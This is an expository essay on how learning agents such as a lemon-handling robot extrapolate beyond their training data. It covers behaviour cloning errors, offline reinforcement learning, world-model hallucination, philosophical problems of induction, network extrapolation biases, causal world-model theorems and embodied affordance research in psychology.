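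Several methods can get around this result. If the learner knows how the system responds to actions, it can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions before taking another observation, can also help. In a stable system, errors fade during each chunk, whereas a flawed policy that reacts at every step keeps feeding them back. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in stable systems, sufficiently long chunks keep the policy's error when it runs within a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long the task.

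The result does not always apply to diffusion policies, which produce each action by gradually refining random noise, because their randomness can differ from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an idealised policy that chooses at random between two opposite corrections. Each choice has a 50% chance of removing the error completely, so the chance that any error remains after t steps is 1 in 2^t, but the rare errors that remain become very large. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of smooth random policies, error in use can still shrink more slowly with extra data than error on the demonstrations does.

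Better data can prevent errors from growing exponentially, even with plain behaviour cloning. If the expert's states are well spread, for example because someone adds noise to the expert's actions, the demonstrations include small displacements and their corrections. The error then grows at most in proportion to the task's length, even if the system is unstable when left alone. If such a system is combined with narrow demonstrations, some tasks make exponential error growth unavoidable for any kind of policy.

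Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of their difficult system, with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. As behaviour cloning trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose, so a low held-out error can be a poor guide to performance in use. Diffusion policies did better, and carrying out chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. Purely random actions caused larger errors at first, but these errors didn't build up, and the random actions eventually did better than the learned policies. The researchers designed this system to be hard, so the simulation doesn't show how often real robots face the problem. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used also had continuous actions, but its shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

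### Learning values from a fixed dataset

The exponential result also covers offline reinforcement learning, even though the agent has recorded rewards that show which actions turned out well and so needn't copy all of them. Offline reinforcement learning also has a further problem of its own.

Many offline methods learn a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts well. Each entry in the dataset contains a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

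y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount and the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. The dataset may contain only a few of these actions in state s′. For the rest, the estimate is an extrapolation by the network that computes Q. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximum can pick an action that nobody tried, and any overestimate then spreads backwards to earlier states.

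Suppose ten actions are available in s′, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each error has an expected value of 0, but the largest of the ten has an expected value of about 1.54, so taking the maximum tends to overestimate the value of s′. If the same happens at every state, the overestimates accumulate. With γ = 0.9, the bias in the targets settles at 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or about 14, although the true values are all 0.

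An agent that keeps interacting with the world can correct an overestimate by trying the overrated action, receiving a poor reward and lowering its estimate, so overestimates can even encourage useful exploration. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't make this correction because it never tries the action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data at the same time, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The agent that didn't choose the actions did much worse in every trial. When an agent learned from a million steps of expert data, it soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took, its value estimates grew without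 limit, and it failed to learn the task.

Their remedy, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), takes the maximum only over actions that resemble those in the data. One network learns to generate actions like the recorded ones, another adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest Q. BCQ is close to behaviour cloning with a single candidate and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. In all of their tasks, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. It did far better than one demonstrator, an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Behaviour cloning beat BCQ only when the data came from a good expert. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a version of BCQ for discrete actions also did better than earlier methods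 on several Atari games.

Later methods follow related ideas. *SMAC* (2026) sorts most of them into those that keep the policy close to the data, those that keep untried actions out of the target, and those that deliberately lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the last idea, known as pessimism, as

pessimistic Q(s, a) = estimated Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

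where the penalty Γ is large when the data contain little like a in state s. If a familiar action has an estimate of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.1, it beats an untried action with an estimate of 1.5 and a penalty of 2. The guarantee for one such method depends on how well the data cover what the best policy would do, so the dataset needn't cover everything. But if the best action is missing from the data, pessimism will tend to steer the agent away from it. These remedies make the agent safer mainly by having it extrapolate less.

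The problem remains a central concern in 2026, and robotics researchers have adopted several of the remedies. *VGAS* (2026) uses a learned value function to choose among candidate action chunks for a vision-language-action model, much as BCQ chooses among single actions. *ROVE* (2026) reports that recent systems improve robot policies with implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates actions missing from the data. ROVE's own method learns the value of situations instead of actions, partly so that it can also learn from videos of people. Letting the agent act again doesn't immediately solve the problem. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) notes that performance usually drops sharply when an agent trained offline begins to learn from new experience.

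### Planning inside a learned world model

An agent can also use recorded data to learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. It uses the model to compare many sequences of actions, then carries out the one with the best predicted result. Both earlier problems can recur. Errors compound because each predicted image becomes the input for the next prediction, and choosing the best predicted result favours sequences whose results the model overestimates.

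Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied such failures in a model with 350 million parameters. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games, and kept ten tasks out of the original training. By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They distinguish three kinds, which arise at different stages:

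- Perceptual hallucination occurs when the model encodes an image. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and goal in the right places but reconstruct the walls of a maze from its training.
- Action-marginalised hallucination occurs when the model predicts the next step. The prediction hardly depends on the action, so the model produces a believable video that the agent can't control.
- Scene-diverging hallucination occurs over many steps. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

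Hansen and Wang argue that all three come mainly from gaps in the training data. The 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Sampling the tasks equally during further training improved the model modestly at every stage, and its predicted videos improved by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. Three signals inside the model also tracked its prediction errors, with absolute correlations of about 0.8. However, the number of frames available for a task was barely better than chance at identifying scenes that would diverge. Coverage must therefore depend on which situations and actions the data contain, not just on how much data there is.

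The model's perception failed badly on the ten new tasks. Its reconstructed images scored 17.3 decibels for accuracy, compared with 38.3 on ten familiar tasks. Retraining only the part that predicts the next step, on data from random actions, barely helped. Retraining the image encoder as well improved the predicted videos by about 14 decibels, because the later stages no longer started from an inaccurate representation of the scene. An existing encoder trained on far more varied video scored 36.6 on the new tasks without any retraining, which also supports the explanation that the failure came from limited coverage in the training data.

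Hansen and Wang then compared ways of collecting 50 new attempts per task. In the "curiosity" method, the agent sought out situations where one of the internal signals predicted hallucination. The table shows how much better the predicted videos were than repeating the last frame, and how well an agent performed when it planned with the model. An agent that took random actions instead of planning scored 0.118.

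| New data for the ten tasks | Video accuracy compared with repeating the last frame (decibels) | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent takes no action | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Data from the curiosity method led to scores within about 10% of those from expert and human data, without needing a skilled player. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so small differences may be due to chance. The experiments also involved no real robots. Still, data from inaction and from random actions greatly improved the predicted videos, but planning scores fell below that of the model with no new data. Hansen and Wang suggest that planning needs accurate predictions mainly around purposeful behaviour, which random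 actions seldom produce.

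## What must stay the same for extrapolation to succeed

Every demonstration that trained the lemon robot used a white plate, so the demonstrations can't show whether the robot should treat a blue plate the same way. A million more with white plates wouldn't help. The robot needs some assumption about what stays the same when the plate changes, a need philosophers described long before robots existed.

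### Why past cases never settle the next one

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Logic can't prove this assumption, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change tomorrow. Experience can't prove it either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past since it always has assumes the conclusion. Hume thought that people make such inferences out of habit.

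Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that assuming resemblance is not enough, because new cases can resemble old ones in incompatible ways. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. Until t, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules disagree about emeralds not examined before t. Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have long used it to make predictions. A newly trained policy has no such history, although one built on a language model may inherit some of ours. For the lemon robot, "put the lemon on the plate" and "put the lemon on the white object" fit the demonstrations equally well. Training may result in either rule, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned that neural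 networks could generalise in such unexpected ways.

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that all learning methods have the same average error rate on inputs outside the training data, whatever those data are. The average gives equal weight to every rule that could assign correct outputs to a finite set of inputs. Suppose the plate is white or blue, the time is day or evening, and the lemon lies on the left or the right. In each of these eight situations, either a firm or a gentle grip is correct. If the demonstrations cover only one situation, 128 rules agree with them. Averaged over those rules, a policy that always repeats the demonstrated grip is right in 3.5 of the other seven situations, and so is a policy that always uses the other grip.

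This means that a learner can beat chance on new cases only if its inductive bias suits the world it acts in. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Learning methods are still not all equally good in practice, because giving every rule equal weight describes a world in which one situation carries no information about any other, and ours is not like that.

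### Straight lines and constants

A network has an inductive bias even if its designers gave no thought to extrapolation. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied feedforward networks, which pass their inputs through successive layers of weighted sums. Between layers, they apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. As an input moves further in one direction, each unit eventually either stays at 0 or stays positive. From then on, the network's output changes at a constant rate.

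That argument shows only that the output eventually becomes straight. Xu and colleagues found that it does so almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions there, the fit was nearly perfect every time (R² above 0.99). They also proved a version of this for idealised two-layer networks, which are infinitely wide and learn in infinitesimally small steps. In these networks, the slope in any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/distance.

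Suppose a cart slows by half a metre per second every second when it brakes. At a speed of x metres per second, forwards or backwards, it needs x² metres to stop. A ReLU network learns this relationship from speeds between −1 and 1. The curve has a slope of 2 at a speed of 1, so the network continues with roughly that slope at higher speeds. For a speed of 3, it predicts about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 metres, but the cart needs 9. A cart that relied on this prediction could brake too late to avoid an obstacle.

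A straight-line default helps when the true relation is also straight, but only if the training data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised networks learn a linear rule everywhere if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin and there are enough examples. Real networks made much larger errors when the training data kept one input constant or included only positive values of some inputs. Suppose the lemon's position is measured from the middle of the table. Demonstrations on only the left half leave out half of the directions, so the robot could go wrong on the right even if the correct movement were a linear function of position.

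Designers can also build the curved part of a relation into the network or its inputs. If the cart's network receives x² as an input, the stopping distance becomes a straight-line function of that input, and the network's default continuation beyond the training data is correct. Xu and colleagues used this idea to explain why graph neural networks, which compute with nodes and the links between them, can find shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training. Finding a shortest path involves adding lengths and taking the smallest total. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained parts only have to learn addition. But the designer has to know which operation the task needs, and nobody can supply the right one for every household task.

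*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found a different default in networks that process images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For an image classifier, that output is the frequency of each class in the training data. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, with shifts that included added noise and sketches in place of photographs. There were exceptions, including adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network.

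Kang and colleagues found that the drift in smaller networks occurs because the signal from an unfamiliar image weakens from layer to layer. Training tunes each layer's weights to the few patterns of activity that familiar images produce, and an unfamiliar image produces activity that matches those weights less well. As the signal weakens, the output comes to depend mostly on the network's biases, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input and which together come close to the best constant answer.

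The two results probably describe different ways of leaving the training data, so a straight line in one and a constant in the other need not conflict. Xu and colleagues made the inputs larger, as when the cart's speed rises from 1 to 3. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the inputs mostly changed in pattern. A noisy photograph is about as large numerically as a clean one, but it activates the learned features less. Both effects can occur in the same network. The networks in Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis have no biases except, in one variant, at the last layer. Without that bias, doubling the input exactly doubles the output, even though inputs of ordinary size with unfamiliar patterns tend to produce outputs near zero. Which behavior matters for a robot therefore depends on whether its inputs grow larger or change in pattern.

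If a network's predictions drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, an agent that uses them can become cautious, provided the constant leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the points an agent would score for each option when labelling images from ten equally common classes. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. A label chosen without looking at the image is right one time in ten, so it earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. As the images became stranger, the predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the agent abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its predictions drifted towards a mixture of the ten labels. The two scored about equally on familiar images, but the agent that predicted points outscored the classifier by a growing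 margin as the images changed.

The same method would need care in a robot. When a policy trained to copy movements with squared error sees something unfamiliar, it will tend to default to the average recorded movement, which may not be safe. If the policy predicts rewards instead, its default depends on which attempts are in the data. If nearly every recorded grasp succeeded, the average reward for grasping is high, and the robot will tend to grasp when it sees something unfamiliar. For the robot to stop by default, the training data must include enough failed grasps that grasping blindly has a lower average reward than stopping.

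### Symmetry

A symmetry is a change that leaves something else the same. If someone moves both the lemon and the gripper ten centimetres to the right, the gripper still needs the same movement to reach the lemon. A policy that receives only the distance and direction from gripper to lemon can therefore treat the two cases as one. In *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) point out that physical laws discovered on Earth extrapolate to distant galaxies in the same way, because they don't depend on place or time.

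Webb and colleagues built such a symmetry into a network that solves visual analogies. Each problem shows squares that differ in size, brightness or position, and the network picks the one that completes the pattern. Before it compares the squares, each feature in the network goes through a normalisation step. The step subtracts the feature's average over the sequence and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. For example, the sizes 10, 12, 14 and 16 have an average of 13 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The sizes 50, 60, 70 and 80 become the same four numbers. A network that has learned only from small squares can thus recognise the pattern in large ones. This considerably improved extrapolation compared with several other methods. (The real network normalises features that it has learned from images, so the match is less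 exact.)

However, actions often depend on absolute size. The normalized sizes −0.45 and 1.34 show which lemon is larger but not how far a gripper must open. Webb and colleagues met this problem with a network that trained on images of a moving, growing square 3 to 13 pixels wide and had to predict squares up to 31 pixels wide. To draw the next image, the network had to multiply by the standard deviation and add the average back. Measuring objects against the agent's own body also keeps the information that an action needs.

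A symmetry can also hold only within limits. Moving the lemon doesn't change the required movement until the lemon is beyond the arm's reach or behind the fruit bowl. A network with the symmetry built in can't learn these exceptions from relative position alone, so it will apply the same movement with no sign that anything has changed.

### New combinations of familiar parts

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu et al., 2023) presents a method that turns some new cases into new combinations of familiar parts. Given a new input, the method picks a training example, called an anchor, and computes the difference between the two. It then predicts from the anchor and the difference, which may both be familiar even if the new input lies outside the range of the training data. This reasoning from particular known cases to a particular new one is called transduction.

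The cart shows how this works. At a speed of 2, the anchor can be 1 and the difference is also 1. The training data include a speed of 1, and many pairs of training speeds differ by 1, such as −0.8 and 0.2. The method learns one list of numbers for each anchor v and another for each difference d, multiplies the lists entry by entry, and adds the products. With three entries in each list, this can represent the stopping distance exactly:

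(v + d)² = v² × 1 + 2v × d + 1 × d²

For v = 1 and d = 1, the products are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to the correct 4 metres. The straight-line default would give about 3.

For this to work, the anchor and the difference must each fall within the range of the training data, and short lists must be enough to describe how they combine. The training pairs must also overlap enough to determine the entries. For the cart, the largest anchor is 1 and the largest difference is 2, so the method can't go beyond a speed of 3. It becomes fragile even near 3, because only pairs at opposite ends of the training range differ by almost 2. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applies the method to offline reinforcement learning and treats it as a special case of building new answers from familiar components. As with symmetry, the method still relies on an assumption, which is now that anchors and differences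 combine in the same way outside the training range as inside it.

### Causal structure and changed environments

Causal relationships can stay the same when appearances change. If wet skin makes lemons slippery in one kitchen, it should do so in the next, whatever the colour of the plates. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that can cope with enough such changes must have learned the causal relationships.

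They describe the environment as a causal model, a diagram of which variables directly affect which, with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision to obtain as much utility as possible on average, where utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is. Its regret δ is the shortfall from the best possible policy:

δ = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

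The distribution shifts in the theorem are interventions that change a variable, such as drying every lemon. The simplest interventions change one variable without regard to the others, and a mixture applies each of several interventions with a given probability. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. According to the theorem, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all such mixtures determine the causal model of everything that influences the utility. If the agent has some regret, one can still recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, someone with the causal model can work out a good policy for each shift.

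A researcher can infer an agent's model from its policy. Suppose a robot must grip a lemon firmly or gently and can't tell whether the lemon is wet. The right grip, firm for a wet lemon and gentle for a dry one, earns 1, and the wrong grip earns 0. The lemon is wet with probability p, which the researcher doesn't know. The researcher tells the robot that someone will dry the lemon with probability q, and asks which grip it would use for increasing values of q. The lemon is now wet with probability (1 − q)p, so an optimal robot changes from firm to gentle when this falls below 0.5. If it changes at q = 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

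To learn whether the tap affects wetness, the researcher repeats the questions and adds that someone has turned the tap on or off. If the robot's answers then change at different values of q, the tap affects wetness. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the intuition behind the general result. To control the utility, an agent needs to know what directly affects it, then what affects those things, and so on back through the diagram.

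The theorem has a strong requirement, that the agent do well under interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less of the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred, but this is less restrictive. An agent that does well without this information would also do well with it, so it needs at least as much knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies this harder case, in which the agent sees only its own history, so anything it learns about its current environment has to be stored in its memory.

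The original proof also assumed that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This holds for a program that labels images, but not for a robot that can knock a lemon off the table. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption and shows how to apply the result to tasks where the agent makes a sequence of decisions and sees only part of the environment's state.

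### World models and new goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues asked what an agent must know if its environment stays the same but its goals vary. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each possible next state, given any state and action. They assume that the agent sees the full state and that its policy isn't random. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and a route from every state to every other.

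A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. This time δ is a failure rate, a relative form of regret. If the best possible agent achieves a goal with some probability, this agent achieves it with at least 1 − δ times that probability. Any agent that meets this standard for all goals up to depth n has a policy from which one can compute each transition probability P, with an estimate P̂ that satisfies

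|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on offering the agent bets. Suppose a squeeze holds the lemon with probability P, and the robot will squeeze it 50 times, each time from the same starting state. At the start, the robot sounds either a low tone, which wins if at most k squeezes hold, or a high tone, which wins if more than k hold. The robot can't influence how many squeezes hold, so it should bet on the more likely outcome, and the researcher can tell from its tone which outcome that is. When k is small, it should sound the high tone. As the researcher raises k, the robot eventually switches to the low tone. With P = 0.8, an optimal robot switches at k = 40, and dividing 40 by the 50 squeezes gives the correct value of P.

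The tone counts as one sub-goal and each squeeze as two, so this goal has a depth of 101. The table gives the bound for this depth and for a depth about ten times greater.

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.060 |
| 0.8 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.179 |
| 0.8 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.057 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

The bound can be loose. With P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the robot would still have to change its tone at exactly k = 40, so the estimate would be perfect. The third row shows that even an agent that usually fails must know its environment well if it achieves very deep goals a tenth as often as the best agent does. But in the last row, where the event has a 1% chance, the possible error is larger than the probability, so the agent's policy may be consistent with the event never happening. A generally competent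 robot needn't have learned, for example, that one squeeze in a hundred bursts the lemon.

The result requires goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the very next state, one can't infer anything definite about the transition probabilities from its policy. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

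A robot needs more knowledge to handle a new environment than to handle a new goal. Suppose wet lemons are always shiny. To plan in the same kitchen, a robot needs to know only that wetness and shine go together. If someone starts polishing dry lemons, it also needs to know that wetness causes shine and that shine doesn't cause wetness. Richens and colleagues point out that when two things change at the same time, transition probabilities alone generally can't show which causes the other. A robot could therefore handle every new goal in one kitchen and still fail in a different kitchen.

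### Objections and extensions

Both theorems establish what a successful agent must have learned, but they don't guarantee that any training method will produce such an agent. "Learned" also has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues show that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the model, but they expressly make no claim about whether the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that the 2024 result leaves open whether and how the agent represents the model internally. It adds that recovering the model requires knowing the agent's goal. Without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't reveal both, because many combinations of goal and model would produce the same behaviour.

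A more serious objection is that few people would ask a robot to make at most 40 of 50 squeezes hold, and a robot that is excellent at household tasks might do very badly at such bets. The bets also make the agent commit at its first action, before it has seen any results. An agent that corrects itself as it goes could do well at many ordinary tasks with much rougher estimates of the probabilities.

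The proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence only on a small set of goals. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, although the environment was tiny. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) develops this idea theoretically, with results that depend on average regret over a set of diagnostic tasks instead of the worst case over all goals. Real agents are competent at some tasks and not others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines what one can certify for specific tasks when an agent's knowledge is incomplete.

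*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act randomly, provided their failure rate is below one half. It also gives simpler bets that suffice for agents that don't act randomly. For example, a robot might choose between making r squeezes in a row hold and making a single squeeze fail. If each squeeze holds with probability P = 0.8, the chance of one failure is 0.2, the chance of seven holding in a row is about 0.21, and the chance of eight is about 0.17. An optimal robot therefore prefers seven successes to one failure, but one failure to eight successes. These two choices alone show that P is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

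Cifuentes' theorem also covers agents that see only part of the state. It implies that a nearly optimal agent must know the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds in general. Cifuentes adds that it might also fail if slow success counted for less, since his proof gives the agent unlimited time to wander at random until it reaches the right state. This matters for applying the theorem to real robots, which have deadlines and limited battery life.

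*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) examines the world model implied by an agent's Q-values (its estimates of future reward for each action) rather than by its policy. It gives conditions under which the Q-values determine a unique model, which matches the real environment when the Q-values are exact. These conditions generally require goals spread widely over the environment, but in experiments, agents trained on only a few goals often encoded the environment's dynamics precisely.

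All these methods require querying the agent about what it would do or inspecting its estimates. Someone with only a recording of past actions faces Goodman's problem again. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that if the training data contain too little variety of action in similar situations, a model can predict accurately while the agent behaves as usual but be much worse at predicting the results of other actions. If everyone who trained the robot squeezed gently, the model may predict the results of gentle squeezes very well but be useless for firm ones. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that a longer recording needn't help. It constructs worlds in which the same agent would produce identical records over any number of attempts, even though errors in its world model account for a different amount of its shortfall in each. The only difference between these worlds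 can be what would happen after actions the agent never takes, so someone has to try those actions to tell the worlds apart.

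## How the body shapes what an agent treats as similar

Nearly anyone who watched the lemon robot's demonstrations would assume that the plate matters but not its colour. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people agree in such cases largely because they have similar bodies. He concluded that a neural network without a body was very unlikely to generalise as people do.

### Dreyfus's argument

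Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, built on the work of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who held that people know the world first of all by acting in it. The argument runs as follows:

1. To learn human skills, a network must treat the same situations as similar that people do.
2. Everything is similar to everything else in indefinitely many ways, and different in indefinitely many others, so examples alone don't determine which similarities matter.
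3. People still generalise in roughly the same way, so something must narrow the possibilities for them.
4. Three things may be enough to do this: the structure of the brain, the order and frequency of a person's experiences, and what satisfies the person.
5. Both the course of a person's experience and what satisfies them depend on the shape and abilities of the human body.
6. A network without a body lacks these constraints, so the odds are overwhelmingly against its seeing the similarities that people see.

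Goodman's "grue" gives a reason to think that examples alone are not enough to determine how to generalize. Dreyfus added an account of how people get past this problem without noticing it.

Brain structure makes some things look similar before any learning takes place. For example, a white plate still looks white as the light fades, so nobody has to learn that plates in daylight and in the evening are alike.

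The body affects what a person experiences, how often and in what order, so in statistical terms it helps to set the training distribution. Infants encounter things within arm's reach early and often, and how these things can be gripped becomes an obvious way to group them. A lemon and a tennis ball allow a similar grip, so they go together, although only one is food.

The remaining constraint is what counts as success. In reinforcement learning, a researcher decides what earns a reward, whereas a person can feel whether an action is going well. Merleau-Ponty thought that people and higher animals always tend towards a "maximal grip" on their situation. A visitor to a gallery moves to the distance at which both the whole painting and its details are clear, and someone picking up a tool shifts their fingers until it sits well in the hand. Situations count as similar if the same response brings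 the person closer to maximal grip. The best distance from the painting or hold on the tool depends on human eyes and hands.

Dreyfus had drawn a stronger conclusion in his 1996 essay *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, writing that networks would not acquire human skills until someone put them into robots with bodies structured like ours. Yet he concedes in the same essay that a being without a body could master chess on an imagined board, as long as it could perceive positions and act to change them. His conclusion must therefore be limited to skills that depend on the body for more than perceiving and acting.

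It isn't always clear which skills those are. Dreyfus's own example is a chair, which invites people to sit because their bodies get tired and bend backwards at the knees, because they have learned to sit, and because they grew up in a culture that uses chairs. He notes that a chair would not have invited sitting in traditional Japan. A network might learn the cultural part from books.

Even if the three constraints fully explain why people generalise alike, something else could lead a network to the same generalisations, so Dreyfus also needs the premise that nothing else would. He supports it mainly by stressing how alien a network is if it has no up or down, front or back, or inside or outside, and no feelings about failure. This makes the premise plausible but doesn't establish it. The claim that bodies shape human generalisation is easier to test, and psychologists have tested it with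 stairs, gaps and hidden toys.

### Steps measured in leg lengths

The American psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for an action that the surroundings make possible for a particular animal. A low wall affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, explain that Gibson took part of this idea from Gestalt psychologists such as Kurt Koffka, who said that objects have a "demand character". Koffka's school held that the perceiver adds this character to the object, but Gibson disagreed. Whether a toddler can climb a wall depends on both the wall and the toddler, and the toddler can misjudge it.

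William Warren put this idea to a test in 1984, in an experiment that *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* calls a reference for anyone measuring how people perceive affordances. He asked short and tall people to judge by eye which steps they could climb without using their hands. The limit in centimetres differed between the groups, but as a fraction of leg length it was nearly constant:

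highest climbable step ≈ 0.88 × leg length

Someone with legs 75 cm long can climb a step up to 66 cm high, while someone with legs 95 cm long can manage about 84 cm. A 70 cm step is therefore too high for the person with shorter legs, at 0.93 of their leg length, but manageable for the other, at 0.74.

Suppose the taller person has never seen a step higher than 50 cm. In centimetres, the 70 cm step is outside their experience. But as a child with 50 cm legs, they often climbed 37 cm steps, which gives the same ratio of step height to leg length, 0.74. Dividing by leg length turns an unfamiliar height into a familiar value, so a case that requires extrapolation in centimetres requires only interpolation in leg lengths. Unlike the normalisation that Webb and colleagues used, dividing by leg length also keeps the information that an action needs.

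Warren's results are also relevant to what Dreyfus says about satisfaction. Warren used measurements of people climbing to predict which step height would take the least energy, and people preferred that height by eye. A simple model of the leg's mechanics predicted the upper limit on step height.

The ratio works only when other physical traits stay in proportion. It fits older adults less well because strength and flexibility also limit how high they can step. Since Warren's participants had been climbing stairs for most of their lives, we can't tell from his results how they came to judge steps this way.

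People may not need experience with a body to judge objects by it. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* reports that human body size marks a boundary between objects people see as things to handle and objects they treat as part of the environment. When participants imagined having a body the size of a cat or an elephant, the boundary moved. This supports Gibson's view that people judge objects relative to a body. It poses a problem for Dreyfus's view, because the participants relied on an imagined body rather than a history of acting with one.

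### Infants at the edge of a gap

Researchers can watch this kind of judgement develop in infants, who learn new ways of moving within months. Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, tested 19 nine-month-olds who had been sitting for an average of 104 days but crawling for only 45. Each infant sat or crawled at the edge of a platform, beside a gap 76 cm deep and up to 90 cm wide. A toy lay on the other side, and a parent called encouragement. There was no safety glass, so an experimenter walked alongside and caught any infant who fell.

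Adolph first measured each infant's limit in sitting and in crawling, defined as the widest gap the infant could span on at least two thirds of attempts. The limit averaged 26.6 cm for sitting and 10.1 cm for crawling. She then tested gaps 6, 12 and 18 cm wider than the infant's limit in each posture, along with the full 90 cm. Adjusting the gaps this way made the risk roughly equal in the two postures. At 12 cm beyond the limit, the chance of falling was 93% for sitting and 94% for crawling.

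When sitting, the infants avoided gaps about as often as they would have fallen. They fell on 19% of trials with risky gaps when sitting and 61% when crawling. Six of them tried every gap when crawling, including the 90 cm one. The infants learned little from falling during the session. When Adolph repeated a gap immediately after a fall, they tried it again 88% of the time.

Adolph compared responses to gaps of the same width and found that every infant responded differently when sitting and when crawling. This counts against the explanation that the infants used one fixed idea of a dangerous gap in both postures, which would have made their crawling judgments look worse because the crawling limit is lower. When crawling, they stretched an arm out over the edge and drew it back as often as when sitting, but they made worse use of what they found. A second experiment with 17 infants and a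 new apparatus gave the same pattern, and eight of them fell into the 90 cm gap when crawling but not when sitting.

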